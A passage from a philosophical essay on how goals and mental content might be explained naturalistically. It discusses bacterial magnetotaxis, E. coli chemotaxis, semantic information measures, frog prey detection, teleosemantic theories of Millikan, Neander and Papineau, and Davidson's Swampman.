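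Philosophers call this the problem of distal content, "distal" meaning far away along the chain of causes. The torpedo had a version of it, since each experiment favoured a description of its goal closer to its sensors. The problem also arises for people. A woman who sees a chair across the room sees a solid object, rather than a stream of light or a pattern of activity in her retinas, or she wouldn't try to sit on it. The problem affects goals as well as perception. If the bacterium's inner state is only about magnetic north, then it can't be aiming at anything beyond north, and it hasn't missed its goal when it dies swimming that way.

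### Learning new clues

An extra sensor doesn't solve the problem. If the bacteria could also find the mud by swimming away from light, their inner state might have the function of indicating "magnetic north or dim light", which is still a list of nearby causes.

Dretske answered by appealing to learning. A dog might first recognise its dinner by the smell, then learn the sound of the tin opener and the rattle of one particular drawer. If it can keep learning new clues indefinitely, there is no fixed list of nearby causes for its inner state to indicate, but the dinner stays the same. Bacteria don't learn this way, so on this view the bar magnet can't make them misrepresent anything.

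Barry Loewer objected in 1987 that learning ends at death. When the dog dies, it has learned only the smell, the tin opener and the drawer, so the list of clues is closed after all. Dretske could appeal to the clues that the dog *might* have learned, though Loewer wasn't sure this would work. Another difficulty is that every clue that leads to the meat also leads to its taste, which is nearer and is presumably what trains the dog, so even an unlimited supply of clues doesn't favour the meat over the taste.

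The requirement also seems too strict, because it implies that a sense that works from birth, without learning, can't be mistaken. By 1988 Dretske no longer required learning for a state to have content, only for its content to explain behaviour. This change reopened the question of how inborn senses represent distant things. Slater argues in *Naturalizing Semantics* that the appeal to learning doesn't establish that error is possible.

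Fodor doubted that the recruiting could start. Selection can favour a state for indicating $C$ only if the state does indicate $C$. By Dretske's definition, this means that the state never occurs without $C$ during the recruiting. A few magnetised rocks on the ancestral seabed would be enough to make the state occur without $C$. Dretske might reply that the rocks violate the channel conditions, but he would then have to specify those conditions without describing them as the ones in which magnetosomes work properly.

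Ruth Millikan, whose own theory begins with whatever uses a signal, raised a more basic objection. A correlation is a fact about many cases, and no single organism can bring it about. Her own visual system can't have the job of making sure that *other* people's visual systems register red only when something red is there. Likewise, a bacterium's magnetosomes can pull that bacterium down, but they don't affect where other bacteria's magnetosomes point. Carrying information may be a by-product of what magnetosomes do, as a heart's thumping is a by-product of pumping blood. Her objection seems right about correlations, though a defender of Dretske could instead define information by what causes a signal on each occasion.

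### Climbing a gradient

*Escherichia coli*, a bacterium that lives in the gut, finds food by alternating between two movements. It swims forward for a second or so, which biologists call a run, and then turns at random, which they call a tumble. As it swims, receptors in its membrane detect certain chemicals, and the cell in effect compares their present concentration with that of the last few seconds. When the concentration is rising, the cell tends to delay its next tumble. Runs toward higher concentrations therefore last longer on average, so the cell drifts that way even though its turns are random.

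In *E. coli chemotaxis is information-limited*, Mattingly, Kamino and colleagues (2021) measured how much information the cells use. They counted only the information that flows from the chemical signal into the cell. The mutual information between the signal and the swimming would also include correlations caused by the swimming itself, since even a cell that sensed nothing would meet rising concentrations whenever it happened to swim up the gradient. They tracked swimming cells to find out what changes in concentration a cell meets. They also held hundreds of cells still, changed the concentration around them by 10 per cent, and recorded the response of an enzyme that helps control the cell's motors.

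In shallow gradients, the cells picked up information at about a hundredth of a bit per second. Finding out before each tumble whether the concentration was rising or falling would take about one bit per second, so the bacterium is close to guessing. It can still climb the gradient because the highest possible climbing speed is proportional to the square root of the information rate, so a cell with a hundredth of the information can climb a tenth as fast. In theory, a hundredth of a bit per second is enough to climb at about 6 per cent of swimming speed. The cells reached about 66 per cent of the maximum speed possible with the information they had.

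In *Chemotaxing E. coli do not count single molecules*, Mattingly, Kamino and colleagues (2024) found that noise in the bacteria's internal signalling limits how much information the cells encode. The cells encode about a hundred times less information than the random arrival of molecules at their receptors would allow. Earlier researchers had conjectured that this random arrival set the limit.

These impressive measurements don't show what the bacterium is after. In the 2021 experiment, climbing the gradient was assumed to be the goal from the start, and the cells were scored by it. They climbed toward methyl-aspartate, a chemical that *E. coli* can sense but can't digest. As with the bar magnet, whether those cells were making a mistake depends on whether we take them to be after food or after the chemical.

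### Scrambling the correlation

Kolchinsky and Wolpert (2018), in *Semantic information, autonomous agency, and nonequilibrium statistical physics*, tried to identify which information matters to a system without first assigning it a goal. They define *semantic information* as the information about its surroundings that a system needs to keep existing. They test for it by scrambling the correlation between the system and its surroundings, leaving everything else alone, and seeing how much this reduces the system's ability to keep existing.

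Suppose a bacterium's food is equally likely to be on its left or its right, and the bacterium always swims to the side with the food. Say it has a 0.9 chance of surviving the day if it reaches the food and a 0.3 chance if it doesn't.

| Food | Bacterium swims | Probability before scrambling | Probability after scrambling | Chance of survival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| left | left | 1/2 | 1/4 | 0.9 |
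| left | right | 0 | 1/4 | 0.3 |
| right | left | 0 | 1/4 | 0.3 |
| right | right | 1/2 | 1/4 | 0.9 |

Before scrambling, the mutual information is $2\times\tfrac12\log_2\frac{1/2}{1/4}=1$ bit, and the bacterium's chance of survival is 0.9. Scrambling replaces $p(x,y)$ with $p(x)\,p(y)$. The bacterium still swims left with probability $\tfrac12$, and the food is still on the left with probability $\tfrac12$, but the bacterium's direction no longer depends on where the food is. Its chance of survival falls to 0.6, so the value of the information is 0.3.

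A system can also carry information that doesn't affect its survival. If the bacterium had another 1,000 bits of this kind about its surroundings, it would have 1,001 bits in total, but only one would be semantic. Kolchinsky and Wolpert measure semantic information by partially scrambling the correlation between the system and its surroundings in every possible way, and finding the least information that leaves the system as well off as before. In one of their models, food is at one of five places in a row, and an agent that starts in the middle knows which one, so it has $\log_2 5$, or about 2.32, bits of information. But the agent can eat anything within one step, so it gains nothing from distinguishing the three middle places, and only about 1.37 bits are semantic.

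The test gives sensible results for many ordinary things. Swapping rocks between fields hardly affects how long they last, and a hurricane moved to another stretch of warm ocean would continue much as before, so neither relies on much information about its surroundings. A bird that has hidden its food for the winter may starve if moved to a different forest, because it relies on knowing where the food is. Kolchinsky and Wolpert suggest that the more semantic information a physical system has, the more it is an autonomous agent.

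They also say that their account allows for misrepresentation, which they identify with information of negative value. Suppose a mutant bacterium senses where the food is and always swims the other way. It survives with probability 0.3, and scrambling would raise this to 0.6. But the mutant's inner state matches the location of the food perfectly, so the fault seems to lie in its response rather than its information. A homing torpedo would also count as misrepresenting, since it would last longer if it lost track of the ship. By contrast, an ordinary mistake, in which a healthy bacterium goes the wrong way once, doesn't give its information negative value, because the information still helps on average.

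The approach does better on the problem of distal content. As long as magnetic north and the mud lie in the same direction, scrambling the cell's correlation with one scrambles its correlation with the other. But suppose we separate them. Cells that we keep pointing at the mud while we turn the magnetic field will live, while cells that we keep pointing north while we move the mud will die. Survival therefore depends on the correlation with the mud. This is an advance on Dretske's account, in which nothing in the magnetosomes' history separates the two.

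It depends, however, on survival being the right standard, and Kolchinsky and Wolpert acknowledge that the scientist chooses how to measure survival. The scientist also chooses the period of time and the boundary between the system and its surroundings. Their own measure of persistence is low entropy, which roughly means that the system stays within a small range of its possible states. They admit that a rhinoceros and a human both have low entropy, so a human who turned into a rhinoceros might count as having persisted. They defend their approach by pointing out that a measure of persistence applies to every physical system, and that nearly any goal requires the system to exist for a while. They also hope that scientists will eventually be able to derive the measure from the system's own dynamics.

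### A forager with a bad sensor

In *Semantic information in a model of resource gathering agents*, Sowinski, Carroll-Nellenback and colleagues (2023) applied the test to a simulated forager. The forager crosses a plane at constant speed, burning fuel, and dies when the fuel runs out. It can detect food up to 4 units away and eat food within 1 unit. When it detects food, it turns toward the food and moves straight until it has eaten.

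They added noise to the sensor so that the forager set off at a slightly wrong angle. If the error can be anything up to a fraction $\eta$ of a half-turn to either side, each detection gives the forager $\log_2(1/\eta)$ bits about the direction of the food. A forager heading for food at the edge of its range still passes close enough to eat it if its error is at most about 14.5 degrees, the angle whose sine is 1/4. At that limit, $\eta$ is about 0.08 and each detection gives about 3.6 bits.

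The simulations ran 10,000 foragers at each of 200 noise levels, each starting with half a tank of fuel, and the results matched the geometry. Foragers that got more than 3.6 bits from each detection lived on average about 15 times as long as a full tank lasts. Extra precision hardly helped them, since it only saved small detours. Below 3.6 bits, lifetimes fell steeply, and a forager with a useless sensor lived only about 0.83 times as long as a full tank lasts. The threshold stayed the same when Sowinski and colleagues changed the forager's speed or had it wander at random between meals.

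This specifies precisely how much information the forager needs. But when the forager misses its food, it doesn't notice, and carries on in a straight line until it happens to run into some other food. In that respect it is less like the torpedo than like the striking snake in the 1943 classification, which moves too fast to adjust its aim. A system can evidently have several bits of semantic information and still not correct its course.

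### A goal or only a dependence?

Rovelli took up an early version of Kolchinsky and Wolpert's model and argued that it connects physics to meaning. In his version, $P$ is the probability that the organism dies within some period, and $\tilde P$ is the same probability once we erase the correlation. The information is directly meaningful if the two differ, and

$$M=\tilde P-P$$

measures its significance. For the bacterium in the table, $M=0.4-0.1=0.3$. If food were plentiful on both sides, $M$ would be zero. Rovelli still counts the correlation as meaningful in that case, though indirectly, because it could help the bacterium in leaner times.

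He also has a better account of the single mistake. The state that sends the bacterium left means "food is on the left", and it is false whenever the food is on the right. This works for healthy bacteria, because the state that sends them left is correlated with food on the left. But in the mutant, that state is correlated with food on the right. Rovelli's definition doesn't settle whether to take the state's meaning from the correlation, which would make it always true in the mutant, or from the direction it sends the mutant, which would make it always false.

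*Does purely physical information have meaning?* (2020), a comment on Rovelli's paper, notes that Shannon defined a *measure* of information, not information itself. So evolution, the other half of Rovelli's title, has to provide whatever makes the information meaningful. Yet $M$ depends only on the organism's chances from now on and doesn't refer to its ancestors. In *Princeton seminars on physics and philosophy* (2024), Rovelli described meaningful information as information that plays a key role in a cell's "aim-oriented behaviour". If "aim-oriented" just means that the behaviour helps the cell survive, this description isn't circular. But then the aim comes from survival, and information only helps the cell achieve it.

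A creature can also depend on something without aiming at it, as a plant depends on magnesium. Suppose a man spends every Friday at his sister's because that is her day off. On Fridays, a factory near his house runs an old boiler that leaks poisonous gas. His whereabouts are correlated with the leak, and if we scrambled the correlation he would probably die sooner. By Kolchinsky and Wolpert's test he has semantic information about the leak, and by Rovelli's that information is directly meaningful. But he has never heard of the boiler and goes to see his sister, so he isn't aiming at anything to do with gas.

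There is no ranking here either, since the numbers in the table come from an observer, as the stone's ranking did. *E. coli* has something a little like a ranking of its own, because its chemistry responds differently to rising and falling concentrations, which affects when it tumbles. But it compares only concentrations it has already been in. It doesn't compare swimming left with swimming right before it sets off. It has no model of states that might come about, so on the ordering proposal it has no aim in the fuller sense.

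One might reply that this asks too much of a bacterium, and that fuller aims could develop from simple dependence. Rovelli's view is similar. He claims to have found only the "first link of the chain" and expects brains, language and society to add the rest. Reading the newspaper rarely saves anyone's life, he says, but it can help people get other information that does. Such abilities may well have begun this way, but that doesn't explain the shopper's preference for bread, which helps her neither to survive nor to learn anything useful.

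Sometimes an animal's aim works against its survival. A Pacific salmon that finds its home stream spawns there and dies, and it might have lived longer if it had lost its way. If survival is the standard, the salmon's good information about the stream has negative value, like the mutant bacterium's information about food. Rovelli sometimes speaks of survival and reproduction together, which would give the right answer about the salmon. But an account that counts reproduction has to explain why leaving descendants should determine what a salmon's inner states are about, and the number of bits those states carry doesn't explain it.

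## Goals from natural selection: the frog and its prey

Teleosemantic theories try to connect leaving descendants with meaning. They derive what an inner state is about from its function, usually its selected-effects function. Dretske's account of magnetic bacteria was an early example, and philosophers have argued about its successors mainly by asking what goes on in a frog when it catches a fly.

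### What frogs and toads respond to

A frog can starve to death surrounded by food if none of it moves. *What the Frog's Eye Tells the Frog's Brain* (Lettvin, Maturana and colleagues, 1959) reports that the frog will also leap at anything the size of an insect or worm that moves like one, including a dangled scrap of meat.

Lettvin and colleagues wanted to know how much of this sorting happens in the eye. Earlier researchers had mostly shone small spots of light on the retina. Lettvin's group instead placed a frog's eye at the centre of an aluminium hemisphere about 36 centimetres across and used a magnet on the outside to move small objects over the inner surface, while an electrode recorded from single fibres of the optic nerve.

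They found four main kinds of fibre. One responded to sharp edges, whether moving or still, another only to moving edges, and a third to dimming. The fourth, which they called convexity detectors, impressed them most. These fibres fired when a small dark object entered their part of the visual field, and kept firing if it stopped there. They responded strongly to a large dark square that entered corner first, but not to one that entered flat side first.

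Lettvin and colleagues also waved a colour photograph of flowers and grass, taken from a frog's height, in front of the eye. The convexity detectors didn't respond. They responded strongly when a fly-sized object moved across the photograph, but not when the object was stuck to the photograph and the two moved together. The researchers were tempted to call these fibres "bug perceivers".

That name was an overstatement, because later researchers found no type of retinal cell that responds specifically to prey. More specific responses appear beyond the retina, in the brain. The neurobiologist Jörg-Peter Ewert and his colleagues studied them in toads by moving black cardboard shapes past the animals at a constant speed and counting their attempts to catch them. Lengthening a small square in its direction of travel, so that it moved like a worm, made the toads try more often, up to a point. Lengthening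 it at right angles to that direction made them try less often. The toads could therefore treat a bar measuring 2.5 by 20 millimetres as prey when it moved lengthwise but not when it moved broadside on. Large squares made the toads back away.

T5.2 cells, which are neurons in the toad's tectum, a visual area of the midbrain, have much the same preferences. *Behavior-Correlated Properties of Tectal Neurons in Freely Moving Toads* reports that these cells fire before the toad turns toward its prey, and that their firing rate depends on the toad's motivation and attention. When a neighbouring area is damaged, both the cells and the toad lose their selectivity. In one toad with this damage, a bar moving broadside on set off a strong burst from a T5.2 cell, and then the toad turned to catch the bar.

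The frog probably has some inner state, or combination of states, that usually occurs when prey is near and helps cause the catch. Philosophers simplify this into a single signal, which we can call $R$, and ask what $R$ is about.

### Food, or something small, dark and moving?

Millikan answers by looking at whatever uses a signal, which she calls its *consumer*. When a beaver slaps the water with its tail, nearby beavers dive for cover. Diving helped their ancestors only when there was danger, so the splash means danger. The same reasoning applies inside the frog:

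1. The consumer of $R$ is the prey-catching system, which shoots out the tongue.
2. Its function is to feed the frog, because selection favoured earlier systems of this type for feeding frogs.
3. Those systems fed frogs only when there was food where the frog snapped.
4. So $R$ means that there is frog food there.

Unlike Dretske's theory, this one doesn't require $R$ to have ever been a reliable sign of food. Food only had to be there often enough for the snapping to benefit the frogs overall.

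However, the third step may include too much in what $R$ means. The ancestral frogs also needed oxygen and gravity, and it would be odd if $R$ were about those. Millikan can exclude them because she counts only conditions that vary with the signal, and oxygen and gravity are always present. But a frog also gained nothing from a fly that carried a deadly infection, or from any fly if a crow was standing next to the frog. By this reasoning $R$ might mean "uninfected food with no crow nearby", which seems too complex for a frog to represent.

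Neander (2017), in *A Mark of the Mental*, starts instead with the system that produces $R$. In her sense, a system responds to something when that thing causes it to do something. A visual system can have the function of responding in a particular way if selection favoured it for doing so. A fly causes $R$ through its size, darkness and movement. Its food value doesn't affect the light that reaches the frog's eye, so no frog's visual system has ever responded to food value. Selection can't have favoured a sensitivity that no frog had, so $R$ means something like "small, dark, moving thing".

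This answer faces the problem of distal content, since light from the fly also causes $R$. Neander therefore adds that if selection favoured responding to both a distant thing and a nearer one, and responding to the nearer one was the *means* of responding to the distant one, the content is the distant one. Frogs respond to flies by responding to light, not the other way round, so the light isn't the content. The condition applies only to things the visual system responds to, and food value isn't one of them. The content therefore isn't food, even if frogs seem to respond to small dark things as a means of responding to food.

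Neander also appeals to the way scientists explain vision. According to the review *Karen Neander's A Mark of the Mental*, she argues that the brain has to extract visual content from what the retinas supply. That input carries information about size and motion but not about nutrition.

Nicholas Agar combined the two answers in 1993. The fly's visible features and its food value both helped cause the selection of the frog's equipment, so he proposed that $R$ means "small, dark, moving food". The three proposals differ on when the frog has made a mistake.

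| What is in front of the frog when $R$ occurs | Millikan: food | Neander: small, dark, moving | Agar: both |
|---|---|---|---|
| a live fly | correct | correct | correct |
| an air-gun pellet rolling past | mistaken | correct | mistaken |
| a dead fly lying still, when a nerve misfires | correct | mistaken | mistaken |
| the frog's own leg | mistaken | mistaken | mistaken |

The last row has some basis in fact, since frogs with damage to the thalamus, a part of the brain, do try to catch their own limbs. This matters because some early participants in the debate assumed that the frog could never be wrong if $R$ meant only "small, dark, moving thing".

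Many people still feel that the pellet has fooled the frog. Neander's theory can partly account for this feeling, because the theory concerns what the frog *sees*. The frog may have correctly seen a small, dark, moving thing and still have snapped in vain, since the function of snapping is to get food. But then the content of $R$ doesn't specify the frog's goal, and we need a separate account of that.

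### Fodor's objection

Fodor thought that natural selection couldn't settle such questions. Suppose that in the pond where frogs evolved, all the flies, and nothing else, were small, dark and moving. A frog that snapped at flies would then have eaten the same things as a frog that snapped at small, dark, moving things, so selection would have favoured both equally. A biologist could describe the function of the frog's detector either way. If the content of $R$ depends on which description she picks, nobody has explained it in natural terms.

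The usual reply is that selection *for* a property is a causal matter. Hearts thump whenever they pump, but selection favoured them only for the pumping. So selection can be for one property and not another, even when the two always occur together.

This is a good reply to the argument as Fodor stated it, but it doesn't tell us which content to give the frog. The fly's appearance set off the tongue and its nutrients kept the frog alive, so both contributed to selection. Neander made the general point in 1995 with an imaginary antelope. A gene changes the shape of the antelope's haemoglobin, so its blood takes up more oxygen. The antelope can then live higher up the mountain, where it finds better summer grazing, stays healthier and has more young. Selection favoured the gene for *all* of these effects. The difficulty comes from the length of the causal chain, not from properties occurring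 together, so it would remain even if the ancestral pond had been full of pale flies and rolling pellets.

Millikan and Neander each have a rule for choosing a link in the chain. Neander chooses what the producing system responds to. Millikan mainly asks which condition explains the consumer's past successes. She is sometimes read as relying on the consumer alone, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that this would only move the problem, since we can describe the frog's motor system as steering toward food or toward small dark things.

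Both rules are naturalistic, but the history of selection doesn't determine which one is right. That seems to depend on what we want content to explain. "Small, dark, moving" helps a physiologist explain why a frog snaps at a pellet, while "food" helps explain why there are frogs that snap at all.

Fodor also tried properties that can't occur without each other, such as having three angles and having three sides in a closed figure with straight sides. We can think of one without the other, but it is hard to see how selection could favour responding to one and not the other. A defender can say that if the two have exactly the same causal powers, they are a single property that we think about in two ways. If their powers differ, as those of hearts and kidneys do, selection can distinguish them.

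Some defenders of teleosemantics are willing to leave the frog's case undecided. *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things* holds that a theory is at fault for allowing several contents only if science and common sense support just one, and it isn't obvious that they do for a frog. Papineau thinks it is debatable whether a system represents anything if it lacks the main features of belief-desire psychology.

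The toad experiments give some support to leaving it undecided what a prey-detecting cell's firing is about. A T5.2 cell responds very weakly to prey if the toad has eaten its fill, so its firing reflects both what is in front of the toad and how much the toad wants to eat. The firing looks partly like a belief and partly like a desire. A shopper's belief that the bakery is open is much the same whether or not she is hungry, so we can ask what the belief is about separately from what she wants. Leaving that question undecided would be much harder to accept in her case.

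### The kimu on the hill

In 1992, Paul Pietroski invented a species called the kimu to explore whether a creature can want something other than what benefited its ancestors. The kimu are colour-blind until a mutation gives some of them a brain state, $B$, that occurs in response to red. They enjoy this state, and climb the nearest hill each morning to see something red, such as the rising sun. Predators called snorf hunt in the valley below at dawn, so the kimu who climb survive. The mutation spreads purely because it keeps them away from the snorf.

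Pietroski thinks the kimu obviously see red and like it. On Millikan's theory, however, $B$ helped the ancestors only when it led them to places without snorf, so $B$ means something like "fewer snorf this way", and nothing in a kimu's brain represents red. Yet a modern kimu may never have met a snorf and might not recognise one. If someone plants a red flag in a crowd of snorf, the kimu will trot down to join them.

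Millikan accepts the conclusion. She thinks the objection confuses the property that a state represents with the property that causes it. Nutrition is invisible, so it can't cause a visual state, but she thinks a tortoise can still have a state that means "chow this way". She suggests this would be impossible if states could represent only their causes.

Carolyn Price, who has a similar theory, defends this reading by arguing that ascribing content should make sense of what a creature does. She argues that avoiding predators is a better reason to climb a hill every morning than looking at flowers.

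Avoiding snorf does the kimu more good than seeing red, but that doesn't make it the kimu's reason for climbing the hill. People climb hills just to watch the sunrise. And if the kimu wants to avoid snorf, its walk toward the flag is hard to explain. We would have to suppose that it makes a disastrous mistake about snorf whenever they stand near something red, and that it can't learn better. A liking for red explains both the climb and the walk toward the flag. Neander's theory handles the case easily, since $B$ has the function of responding to red, but as with the frog, this tells us what the kimu sees and not yet what it wants.

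The kimu could have come to like red because liking red benefited its ancestors, without liking the benefit itself. Millikan can insist that her theory gives the content that matters for biology. But the ordering proposal needs the content that explains which outcome a creature will choose, and the flag tests that fairly directly.

### What the fridge was for

In *The Teleological Theory of Representation*, David Papineau (1993) takes a desire's content to be the effect that selection favoured it for producing. A belief's content then comes from what must be true for the action it prompts to satisfy the desire.

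In his example, a woman goes to the fridge. She has a desire $D$ and a belief $P$, and we don't yet know the content of either. We first work out the content of $D$ from its history. Selection favoured the capacity to form desires of this type because they led people to eat, so $D$ is a desire for food. Together, $D$ and $P$ send her to the fridge. Going there will get her food only if there is food in it, so $P$ is the belief that there is food in the fridge. If her flatmate has eaten everything, $P$ is false and $D$ goes unsatisfied.

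Without the history, we could say only that true beliefs lead to satisfied desires, which Papineau compares to a single equation with two unknowns. We could just as well say that she wants *light* and believes that opening the fridge will give her some. This pair also fits the rule, because the bulb comes on when she opens the door. The history rules it out, because selection never favoured $D$ for producing light.

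She also assumes that the door will open and that the noise in the kitchen is only the cat. The truth of $P$ guarantees her food only if these other beliefs are true as well, and it would be circular to use their truth to explain what truth is. Papineau responds by settling the contents of all her beliefs at once, as one solves simultaneous equations.

Papineau also considers a belief that is useful when it is false. Natural selection may have inclined people to believe, before an unavoidable fight, that they won't get hurt, because those who believe it don't flinch. This seems to imply that the belief is true whenever it prevents flinching, even if the fighter gets hurt. Papineau replies that preventing flinching is a special purpose, and that content depends on the normal purpose of beliefs, which is to satisfy desires. If a coward who wants above all to stay unhurt goes into battle because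 of this belief and is wounded, his desire isn't satisfied, so the belief was false.

The long causal chain is a problem here too. Selection favoured sexual desire because it led to babies, but plenty of people want sex and don't want babies. Papineau thinks natural selection gave people short-term goals, such as warmth, sex and chocolate ice cream, that in the past correlated fairly well with reproduction. In his view, it didn't build them to work out what will leave the most descendants, probably because the calculation would be too hard. As evidence, he points out that people keep eating chocolate after they learn that it is making them fat and won't help them reproduce.

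This seems right about people, but the evidence comes from how they behave when they know the facts, not from the history of the desire. The same test would count against Millikan and Price on the kimu. If a kimu learned what snorf were and still headed for the flag, it would be hard to argue that it wanted to avoid them. Papineau could add that nearly every desire has helped with leaving descendants, while sex is the particular contribution of this one. That is a sensible way to choose a link in the chain, but it is an extra principle that needs its own defence.

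Selection can also happen within a single life. Papineau counts learning as selection when a desire persists because of its results. He imagines a woman who keeps wanting to visit a certain spot in a park without knowing whether she goes for the flowers, the quiet or something else. Everyday psychology may have no answer, but on his theory the desire is for whichever effect of her earlier visits has kept it going.

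### New desires, rain and cigarettes

Some desires have no history that could give them their content. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a wish to dance around a magnolia tree under bright stars with two carrots for horns. Presumably nobody has ever wanted this before. If a desire gets its content from what earlier desires of the same type have done, the first person to have this one doesn't want anything in particular, even though she is already acting on it.

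A farmer's desire for rain tomorrow is different. The desire is old and common, but it has never made rain fall, so selection can't have favoured it for producing rain.

A desire to smoke generally does lead to smoking. But smoking has not helped people survive or reproduce, so it is hard to see how natural selection could have favoured the desire because it leads to smoking. Learning may help explain this desire, because a cigarette can reward the smoker even while it harms her. It is much less help in explaining the desire to blow up an aeroplane in somebody who has never done it before.

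The natural reply to all three cases is that contents are built from parts. Most English sentences are new to the people who hear them, but people understand them because they know the words. Similarly, the concept of rain may get its content from ordinary useful thoughts, such as the belief that it is raining, which makes somebody fetch a coat. The farmer can then use that concept in a desire that achieves nothing. The dancer already has concepts of trees, carrots and horns, and the bomber has concepts of aeroplanes and explosives.

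Critics say it would be ad hoc to derive the content of whole beliefs and desires directly from selection where that is convenient, as with the belief about the fridge, and from their parts only where it is awkward, as with a desire to destroy an aeroplane. Papineau gives a reasonable answer in his 1993 chapter, where he proposes to start from the parts of beliefs in every case. Each concept contributes to the conditions under which the beliefs containing it lead to success, and those contributions determine what each belief is about. He needs this anyway to explain why the belief that snow is white isn't about grass being green, given that both are always true.

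Millikan has another way to handle novelty. An octopus can change its skin to match a seabed that no octopus has ever seen. The pattern is new, but its function of hiding the octopus on that particular seabed derives from the older function of the mechanism that made it. A newly learned desire could likewise derive its function from the mechanisms of learning.

The reply from parts seems to me the best available, but it doesn't explain how simple concepts give rise to complicated ones. Kim Sterelny, who is sympathetic to teleosemantics, expected "appalling difficulties" in extending it to human beliefs and desires. The reply also doesn't explain what makes a thought a desire, since the farmer can combine the same concepts to believe that it will rain, to fear it or to hope for it. His state must be a desire because of how it affects what he does, or would do if he could change the weather.

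### Responding without saying anything

Daniel Hutto and Erik Myin think this approach fails to explain content. They agree that natural selection can give animals signals that track the world, help to produce the right response, and sometimes fail. Mann and Pain (2021), in *Teleosemantics and the hard problem of content*, use car headlights that come on automatically in the dark as an example of such a signal. But Hutto and Myin deny that these signals also have the function of representing things as being a certain way. A frog's visual state may have the function of getting the tongue out when a fly goes by, without anything in the frog being true or false. In their view, minds have content only where social practices support it.

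Mann and Pain find two demands in this objection. One is that a state with content must be capable of being true or false. Hutto and Myin argue that teleosemantics relies only on correlations and functions, and that adding a function to a correlation doesn't produce truth. Mann and Pain allow that this might be a problem for Dretske's and Neander's theories, but think Millikan's avoids it. Their example is the honeybee, which dances in the hive to direct other workers to food. Dances correlate with food overall, but each dance also corresponds to one particular place. The way the watching bees use dances to find food determines which place that is supposed to be, so a dance is wrong if there is no food there.

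Hutto and Myin could answer that the dance has merely failed to do its job, as a blunt knife does, and nobody calls a blunt knife false. But a blunt knife fails because of a fault in the knife, whereas a bee might perform exactly the dance that led her sisters to clover yesterday and send them today to a field that the farmer has just mown. The only thing wrong with the dance is that it doesn't match the world. We expect more than this of a true or false statement, but it is hard to say what is missing without simply requiring a language.

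The other demand is to explain how people can think of the same thing in different ways. Someone can think of Eisenhower without thinking of him as Truman's successor. Hutto and Myin argue that selection can't explain this difference, because something that helped an animal's ancestors helped them no matter how we describe it. Mann and Pain reply that teleosemantics doesn't have to explain it, because Millikan has another solution to the puzzles that led philosophers to believe in such ways of thinking.

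That may be good enough for bees, but it is more worrying for an account of aims. A man who shoots at what he takes to be a tree stump, when it is actually his father, would never have raised his gun if he had known. He would rank "hit the stump" well above "hit my father", although in this case they are the same event. Whatever the right theory of such cases is, a ranking of outcomes has to be able to treat them as two different outcomes.

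### From satisfaction to preference

Even if one of these theories gives the right content for every belief and desire, it doesn't follow that anyone prefers one thing to another. According to Papineau's *Teleosemantics*, a representation divides the possibilities into those that would make it true and those that wouldn't. A desire similarly divides them into those that would satisfy it and those that wouldn't, but that division doesn't rank one group above the other.

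Suppose the shopper wants bread and also wants crackers, but has only enough money for one of them. Let $b$ be the outcome in which she has the bread and $c$ the outcome in which she has the crackers. Each outcome satisfies exactly one of her desires, so we can't tell which she prefers by counting satisfied desires. We can't tell from the contents of the desires either, because they are the same whichever outcome she ranks higher. We need to know how strong the desires are.

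Selection may help explain differences in strength. In the hunting season, a toad that sees a predator and a worm together will flee. In the mating season, a male will ignore both and go to a female. It is easy to think of reasons why selection would have favoured this order of priority. But this is an order among responses to things in front of the toad. Nothing in these experiments suggests that the toad compares a future in which it has eaten with one in which it has mated.

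For creatures that do compare futures, a defender of teleosemantics could propose that desires have the function of being as strong as their usefulness warrants. Papineau does hold that desires vary because different results are suitable at different times. But this function would at most determine how strong a desire is *supposed* to be. A smoker's desire for a cigarette may be much too strong by that standard, and she still prefers a cigarette to a walk. Her ancestors may help to explain how she came to have that preference, but it is presumably hers because of how her desires for the cigarette and the walk now compete for control of what she does.

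## Aims without a history: the accidental replica

We can test whether a person's preferences depend on her ancestors by imagining somebody who has none. In 1987 the philosopher Donald Davidson imagined lightning striking a dead tree in a swamp while he is standing nearby. The lightning reduces his body to its elements and, by coincidence, turns the tree into an exact physical copy of him. The copy, which he called Swampman, walks out of the swamp, seems to recognise Davidson's friends and returns their greetings in English. It moves into his house and seems to write philosophy articles, and nobody can tell it apart from him.

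Davidson thought the replica would have no thoughts at first. It couldn't *recognise* his friends, because it had never met them. But he was worried about the replica's own past rather than its ancestry, and he added that it only needed time to acquire a past. Theories based on natural selection seem to lead to a harsher conclusion:

1. A brain state is a desire for water only if it has the right function.
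2. It has that function only if selection favoured earlier states of its type, or the mechanisms that produce it.
3. Selection has never favoured any of the replica's states or mechanisms.
4. So when the replica kneels by a stream and drinks, it doesn't want water.

In an informal survey described in *Teleosemantics and Swampman*, this was the main thing that kept naturalist philosophers from accepting teleosemantics.

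The case also matters for the ordering proposal. The replica has an exact copy of whatever in Davidson's brain modelled the stream and ranked drinking above staying thirsty, and that copy makes the replica kneel. If the replica still has no aim, then something besides its present state must help determine whether a brain state counts as a model or as a ranking.

### Accepting the result

Millikan had already accepted in 1984 that an accidental double of a person would have no beliefs, intentions or hopes. She defends this in *On Swampkinds* by asking what makes a science of human psychology possible. A student can learn about frogs in general by dissecting one, because frogs copy their genes from a common stock and selection removes most of the harmful changes. Humans resemble each other for the same sort of reason, but Davidson and his replica resemble each other because their insides are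 the same. Davidson therefore belongs to two kinds, but neither kind contains both the replica and the rest of us.

She also argues that none of the replica's organs works properly or improperly. Its brain would make good soup for cannibals, and that is as much the brain's function as thinking is. Since nothing determines whether the replica is using its brain correctly, she concludes that it doesn't think at all.

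If the replica caught pneumonia, a doctor would have good reason to expect antibiotics to work. Millikan can say that the doctor is making two inferences, one from humans to Davidson and another from Davidson to his double. That protects her claim about kinds, but it shows only that human psychology isn't the science that covers the replica. The replica might still be thirsty.

Millikan's other argument is better. The person who sets off a thought isn't always the person it is about. The replica may see the sister of Davidson's wife in the garden one evening, mistake her for his wife, and never find out. So we have to consider what *would* set off the replica's thoughts about the wife, and decide which imaginary situations count. For example, we have to decide whether the wife may wear a disguise, whether her double may be moved from Australia to the house next door, and whether a short-sighted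 replica may have glasses and, if so, a telescope. We can't just specify "normal conditions", because the replica has no species and no past to determine what is normal for it. Millikan concludes that only history can settle what a thought refers to.

A defender of the replica has to answer this argument, but it works best for thoughts about particular people and things. When the replica kneels by the stream, its present dispositions seem enough to settle that it is trying to drink rather than stand on its head.

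### A discovery about our world

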